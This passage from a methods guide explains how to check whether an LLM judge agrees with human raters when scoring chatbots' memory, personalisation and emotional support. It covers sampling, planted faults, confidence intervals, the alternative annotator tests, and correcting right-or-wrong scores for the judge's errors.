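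### Choose the raters and measure their agreement first

Raters who judge a system's memory need the user's history, or at least a dated list of facts about the user. Users should rate personalisation, and either users or clinicians should rate emotional support, depending on the claim being made.

A user's rating of personalisation can't be checked against a second rater's, because nobody else can judge how well a conversation was tailored to that user from the user's own point of view. The team can instead ask users to rate some conversations again a week later. If users repeat their own score only 70% of the time, exact agreement of 65% between judge and user is quite good.

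For memory and for clinicians' ratings of support, at least three people should score the same conversations independently before anyone looks at the judge's scores. Training the raters helps. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), experts who compared answers with reference answers first did a pilot of 350 tasks and had to reach 80% accuracy before the main rating began. Their weighted kappa was 0.79, but a team rating emotional support should expect lower agreement because it has no reference answer to compare with.

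If the raters hardly agree with each other, the team should revise the rubric and collect new ratings before it tests the judge. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) recommends chance-corrected human agreement of at least 0.2 before testing whether a model can replace a rater. In the paper's simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed the test when human agreement was below 0.1, but never when it was higher.

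### Choose the conversations

A random sample of the team's 1,000 conversations might consist almost entirely of 5s, which was the main weakness of the 30-dialogue check in ES-MemEval. A better sample includes conversations from every score level and both versions. The results then need weighting because the sample has a different mix of scores from the full set.

In this invented example, people rate 20 conversations from each score level.

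| Judge's score | Share of all conversations | Judge's average minus human average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | +0.6 |
| 4 | 15% | +0.3 |
| 3 or less | 5% | −0.2 |

The simple average of the three differences is 0.23 points. Weighting them by how common each score is gives

$$0.80 \times 0.6 + 0.15 \times 0.3 - 0.05 \times 0.2 \approx 0.52$$

so the judge is more than twice as lenient as the unweighted sample suggests.

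A team with several judges can also choose which items people will rate by how far the judges agree. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) had three models vote on yes-or-no questions about chatbots' replies, such as whether a reply mentioned a task the user had since deleted. Three people then answered 25 questions from each voting pattern.

| Judges' votes | Human agreement with the majority |
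|---|---|
| Three yes | 96.0% |
| Two yes, one no | 82.7% |
| One yes, two no | 82.7% |
| Three no | 92.0% |

Split votes are an easy way to find doubtful cases, but unanimous votes need checking too, because a mistake shared by all three judges produces a unanimous vote. The study's overall agreement of 88.3% was calculated as if the four vote patterns were equally common, although most votes were unanimous. If 90% were unanimous, divided evenly between yes and no, overall agreement would be about 93%. The annotators saw the reply and the question but apparently not the user's history, so they couldn't have noticed when a question was based on a wrong fact.

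Even a well-chosen sample may contain few serious failures, so the team should plant some. It can copy a good conversation, introduce one fault, and have human raters and the judge score both versions without knowing which is which. Outdated facts work well for testing the memory scale. For example, the chatbot might recommend another biography based on a user's earlier preference for non-fiction, although the user has since moved to contemporary novels. For personalisation, the team can replace a suggestion with one that suits somebody else, and for emotional support it can remove the chatbot's question about a worrying remark.

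People have to confirm that each planted fault makes the conversation worse, because some won't. The team should also report the results for these conversations separately, because planted faults are often more obvious than natural ones and mixing the two can make the judge look better than it is.

### Hide the systems and separate the families

Neither the raters nor the judge should know which system produced a conversation. This means removing model names and shuffling the order. The raters also shouldn't see the judge's scores. Hiding names doesn't prevent self-preference, as the experiment with doctors' questions showed, so the judge should come from a different model family than the systems under test.

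It is hard to avoid self-preference, a judge's bias toward its own company's models, when the systems come from many companies. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*, a study of 25 models, used judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and let none of them rate models from its own company. Ten of the models therefore had two judges and the other fifteen had three. This protects against self-preference, but if the excluded judge is stricter than the others, its company's models get higher scores than they would with all three judges. A single judge from a company with no system in the test avoids both problems, if one is good enough.

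### How many conversations

If the judge and a rater give the same score to 26 of 30 conversations, their exact agreement is 86.7%. But the 95% confidence interval, a range of true values that fit this result reasonably well, runs from roughly 70% to 95%. The judge could plausibly disagree with the rater on anywhere from about 5% to 30% of conversations.

| Matching scores | Exact agreement | 95% confidence interval |
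|---|---|---|
| 26 of 30 | 86.7% | 70% to 95% |
| 87 of 100 | 87.0% | 79% to 92% |
| 260 of 300 | 86.7% | 82% to 90% |

These intervals assume that the conversations are independent. Thirty conversations with the same three users contain less information than thirty with different users.

However large the validation set is overall, it needs enough planted faults to estimate how often the judge misses them. A judge that catches all 20 planted faults could still miss up to 14% of such faults, since a judge with that miss rate would catch all 20 about one time in twenty. If it catches all 60 in a larger set, this upper limit falls to about 5%. Twenty examples are too few for a fault that could endanger someone, such as ignoring a sign of suicide risk.

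Comparing two versions takes more ratings still. The question is whether the judge is more lenient towards one of them, and the margin of error for the difference in leniency is about

$$1.96 \times s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of rated conversations per version and $s$ is the standard deviation of the judge's score minus the human score. For GPT-4o's empathy scores in the comparison with psychiatric experts, $s$ was about 0.85. With 50 conversations per version, the margin is 0.33 points. Reducing it to 0.2 takes about 140 per version, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 555. A team whose two versions differ by 0.1 points is therefore unlikely to be able to show that the difference isn't due to the judge. Having each simulated user talk to both versions can help, if the judge makes similar errors on the two conversations.

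### Single conversations and whole systems

The team has to test the judge at the level at which it will use the scores, whether single conversations or system averages. The study of 25 models tested both levels by having 151 people score 300 replies on five traits and comparing their scores with those of its three judges. For single replies, the correlation between the average human score and the average judge score ranged from 0.14 for deference (staying in scope and withholding judgement) to 0.60 for guardedness (refusing and being cautious). For model averages, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.78.

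| Trait | Single replies (ICC) | Model averages (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Boldness shows how misleading it can be to report agreement only by model or only by reply. A developer could use these judges to get a rough idea of which models are bolder, but their scores for individual replies would be nearly useless.

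Even the correlations for model averages are uncertain, because they are calculated from only 25 models. The 95% interval for the boldness correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.8.

Noise in the human ratings lowers the correlations at both levels. The reliability of the raters' average for a single reply was 0.43 for guardedness and 0.20 for deference. Dividing a correlation by the square root of that reliability estimates what it would be with perfectly reliable human ratings:

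$$\frac{0.60}{\sqrt{0.43}} \approx 0.91 \qquad \frac{0.14}{\sqrt{0.20}} \approx 0.31$$

The judges seem to agree with the human raters on guardedness about as closely as the reliability of the human ratings allows. They fall short of that limit on deference, and they also agreed poorly with one another about it.

The researcher chose the 300 replies to cover low, middle and high judge scores, which makes agreement look better than it would in a random sample. When the judges' averages covered all 2,500 replies instead, the correlation for guardedness fell from 0.78 to 0.63. Part of that drop may be because the people and the judges were then mostly rating different replies.

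A team with only two versions of a system can't validate a judge by correlating its average scores with the human averages, because two points always lie on a straight line. It has to compare how lenient the judge is towards each version, relative to human raters.

### Can the judge replace a rater?

Agreement figures don't say how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. It asks whether the judge matches a group of raters about as well as one of the raters does, and it needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. For scores on a scale, it works like this:

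1. Leave out one rater. For each conversation, calculate how far the judge's score is from the remaining raters' scores, and how far the left-out rater's score is from them. The distance is the root-mean-square difference.
2. Find the share of conversations in which the judge is at least as close as the left-out rater ($\rho^f$), and the share in which the rater is at least as close as the judge ($\rho^h$). Ties count towards both.
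3. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$. The margin $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge being cheaper: 0.2 if the raters are experts, 0.15 if they are trained annotators and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the repeated tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose three clinicians rate 100 conversations. Compared with the first clinician's ratings, the judge's are closer to those of the other two in 20 conversations, further away in 22 and equally close in 58. The judge therefore does at least as well as the clinician in 78 conversations ($\rho^f = 0.78$), and the clinician does at least as well as the judge in 80 ($\rho^h = 0.80$). The judge is slightly worse, but it wins the comparison with a margin of 0.2 ($p \approx 0.003$). It would not win with the crowdworkers'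 margin of 0.1 ($p \approx 0.11$). Passing the test therefore means that the judge is "not much worse than a rater". Because the outcome depends on the margin, a team has to set it before seeing the results.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets. In one, four experts had rated the emotional support that language models gave to queer young people. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each won against three of the four experts, while Gemini 1.5 Pro won against none. All six models passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the ten aspects rated, which often required more emotional or contextual understanding. No model, including GPT-4o, passed on a set of MT-Bench comparisons rated by experts. Each comparison had only about two ratings, so this result is weak evidence against the judges, but it shows that a judge can match human agreement on average and still fail a formal test.

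When scores bunch at the top, the test can pass a judge that gives every conversation the same score. If all three clinicians give a 4 to the same 10 conversations and a 5 to the other 90, a judge that always gives a 5 ties with each clinician 90 times and loses 10 times, so $\rho^f$ is 0.90 and $\rho^h$ is 1.00. With the experts' margin, this judge passes comfortably ($p < 0.001$). Calderon and colleagues offer a modification for unbalanced labels, and including enough poor conversations in the sample also prevents the problem.

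AltRA-Test, the successor by some of the same researchers, handles this example better because it uses a chance-corrected measure. It also works when different people rated different conversations, which is common with crowdworkers. The procedure repeatedly draws a random sample of the conversations, with three human ratings for each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's score. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human ratings ($R_h$) with alpha for the mixed ratings ($R_m$). The judge passes if

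$$R_m - R_h + 0.1(1 - R_h) > 0$$

in at least about 95% of the samples. In other words, adding the judge may increase the raters' disagreement by at most 10%. In the example with the clinicians, $R_h$ is 1, and the judge that always gives a 5 would lower alpha to about 0.47 and fail.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra but no Claude model. About 100 items were often enough for the test. With the default prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Using the best of up to five prompting methods for each model raised the number to 95, though more attempts also mean more chances to pass by luck. The dataset mattered more than the model. On the Loneliness dataset, no model passed; human agreement was 0.90, and replacing one rater with a model lowered it to 0.61 at best.

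One dataset's images had known labels, which made it possible to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

*Judge's Verdict* uses a different rule. Han and colleagues had 54 models score 1,994 answers against reference answers and compared them with three human raters. A judge first needs a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. If it has one, they calculate its average kappa with the three people and compare it with the kappas among the people themselves:

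$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{human}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the three kappas between pairs of people. A judge with $z$ between −1 and 1 counts as human-like. A judge with $z$ above 1 agrees with people more than they agree with each other. Han and colleagues say this could mean either that the judge is more reliable or that it oversimplifies. Of the 54 models, 36 passed the first step, and 27 of those also passed the second, including four with $z$ above 1.

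The second step is useful as a description but unreliable as a pass/fail rule in a small study, because a standard deviation based on three kappas is imprecise. If the human kappas are 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, a judge with 0.79 gets a $z$ of −2.8 and fails, but if they are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, a judge with only 0.72 gets −0.98 and passes. A judge can therefore pass more easily when some pairs of people agree much less than others.

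For clinicians' ratings of emotional support, AltRA-Test is probably the best of these rules if the clinicians agree well enough. None of the rules works for first-person ratings of personalisation, because each conversation has only one qualified rater. For those ratings, the team can compare the judge with simple alternatives, such as always choosing the more popular version, and with how consistent each user's own ratings are. No rule based on human ratings can detect a mistake that the judge and the raters share.

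### Correcting a right-or-wrong judge

Where the judge marks answers as right or wrong, as on memory questions, the team can correct the overall score for the judge's known errors. It needs two figures from a set of answers that people have also marked, called the calibration set. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Then

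$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If the judge accepts 85% of a chatbot's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, the estimate is

$$\frac{0.85 + 0.60 - 1}{0.95 + 0.60 - 1} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82$$

The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. They would not cancel for a weaker chatbot. If a chatbot answered only half of the questions correctly, the same judge would accept about 68% of its answers. The judge also shrinks differences between chatbots to 55% of their true size, so a ten-point improvement would appear as 5.5 points.

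The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that takes this into account. The approximate variance behind it is

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

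where $p$ is the observed rate over $n$ answers, $\theta$ the corrected rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity from $m_1$ correct answers and $q_0$ the specificity from $m_0$ wrong ones.

Suppose the 85% comes from 1,000 answers, and people marked another 200, 160 as right and 40 as wrong. The full method, which adds small adjustments, gives a 95% interval of about 73% to 90%. Ignoring the judge's errors would have given 83% to 87%. Even if the judge graded unlimited extra answers, the interval would only narrow to about 75% to 89%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

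More human labels therefore help most, and the choice of answers to label also matters. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten right and ten wrong answers, then using the results to decide how many more of each to collect. The calibration set may contain a larger share of wrong answers than the test set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Planted errors are risky here because, if they are easier to catch than natural ones, they will inflate the estimate of the judge's specificity.

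A judge's error rates can also differ between chatbots. In the LoCoMo audit, the judge rejected about 89% of specific errors but only 37% of vague answers. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of the answers from each of two chatbots, with a sensitivity of 0.95 for both. If its specificity is 0.60 for one chatbot, whose errors are often vague, and 0.89 for the other, the corrected rates are 82% and 88%. Using one specificity for both would hide this difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using a shared calibration by default and asks researchers to justify it. It adds that even modest leftover bias can produce a false winner when two systems are nearly tied.

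The formula assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and that people can tell which. It applies to checklist questions, such as whether the chatbot mentioned a deleted task, but not directly to average scores from 1 to 5.

### When raters have good reasons to disagree

Two raters can disagree without either being wrong, which Guerdan and colleagues (2025) call rating indeterminacy. Suppose a chatbot asks a grieving user whether she wants advice or just company. One clinician might give this a 5 because it respects her wishes, and another might give it a 3 because it makes her decide what she needs.

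Asking raters for a single score hides which other scores they would accept. If they mark every acceptable score, the judge is wrong only when its score falls outside all of their ranges. Having raters score some conversations twice also helps to separate real differences of opinion from carelessness. If two clinicians each repeat their own scores but still disagree with each other, more training may only teach one to imitate the other.

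The alternative annotator test isn't designed for such cases, since it rewards judges that stay in the middle. Suppose three users score the same kind of reply 5, 5 and 1, and a judge gives it a 4. Whichever user the test leaves out, the judge's score is closer to the remaining two than that user's score is, so the judge beats all three users even though none of them would have given a 4. Calderon and colleagues prove more generally that a judge that always gives the raters' average score is, on every item, at least as close to the remaining raters as the one left out.

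Omar and colleagues offer two variants of their test for studies in which the range of opinions matters. In the first, a judge fails if it reduces agreement or increases it too much, because a judge that makes ratings more uniform conceals disagreement. The second runs the test separately for each group of raters. They tried the second on DICES-350, which contains conversations rated for safety by people from 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed for the raters as a whole, but only Gemma 3 12B passed for every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna failed for Latinx raters. With 13 separate tests, a good judge may fail one by chance, so a failure is a reason to collect more ratings from that group.

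### Choosing a judge and checking it again

The team can use human ratings to choose the best of several candidate judges, but it then needs fresh conversations to measure how well that judge agrees with people, because luck inflates the winner's original score. If five judges each have a true agreement of 80% with people and make independent errors, the best score among them on 50 conversations will average about 87%. The same problem arises when the team tries several prompts and keeps the one that agrees best.

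A validation result holds only for the judge, prompt and settings that the team tested. A vendor may withdraw a model or update it under the same name, so the team should use a fixed, dated version where one exists and store the validation conversations with their human ratings. When the model changes, the team can have the new judge score the stored conversations within minutes, without paying the raters again.

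The team should first compare the old and new judges' scores for the same conversations. If the change in individual scores has a standard deviation of half a point, 100 conversations are enough to detect an average shift of about 0.1 points. The team should also check whether the new judge scores both versions of the chatbot by the same standard, still detects the planted failures and agrees with human raters on each scale. These checks are needed even if the average is unchanged, because the new judge could score memory lower and empathy higher.

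If the scores have shifted, the team has to rescore its old conversations before comparing them with new ones. Otherwise a change of judge may look like an improvement in the chatbot. Pairwise verdicts tend to drift less, which is partly why Lv and colleagues used them to calculate Elo ratings, a chess rating system based on wins and losses. But the team has to check pairwise verdicts too, because a new judge may prefer a different style.

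Stored conversations eventually stop being representative. A new chatbot may make mistakes that don't appear in them, so the team should add some recent conversations at each check. It should also keep at least part of the set private. Calderon and colleagues note that judges may have seen public datasets such as MT-Bench during training, which could inflate their agreement with the published ratings.

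### What a paper should report

- The claim that the scores are meant to support, for each scale.
- The exact judge version, full prompt, settings and date, and what information the judge saw.
- Who the human raters were, what they saw, and how far they agreed with one another.
- How the team chose the conversations, how many came from each system and score level, and how it weighted the results.
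- The full distribution of judge and human scores, including the share of top scores.
- Leniency and agreement for each scale and system, with confidence intervals and an explanation of which sources of uncertainty they cover.
- The share of natural and planted failures that the judge caught, reported separately.
- Any decision rule, with the margin fixed in advance, and any judges or prompts that the team tried and rejected.
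- For right-or-wrong scores, the raw and corrected rates, the sensitivity and specificity, and whether the calibration was separate for each system.
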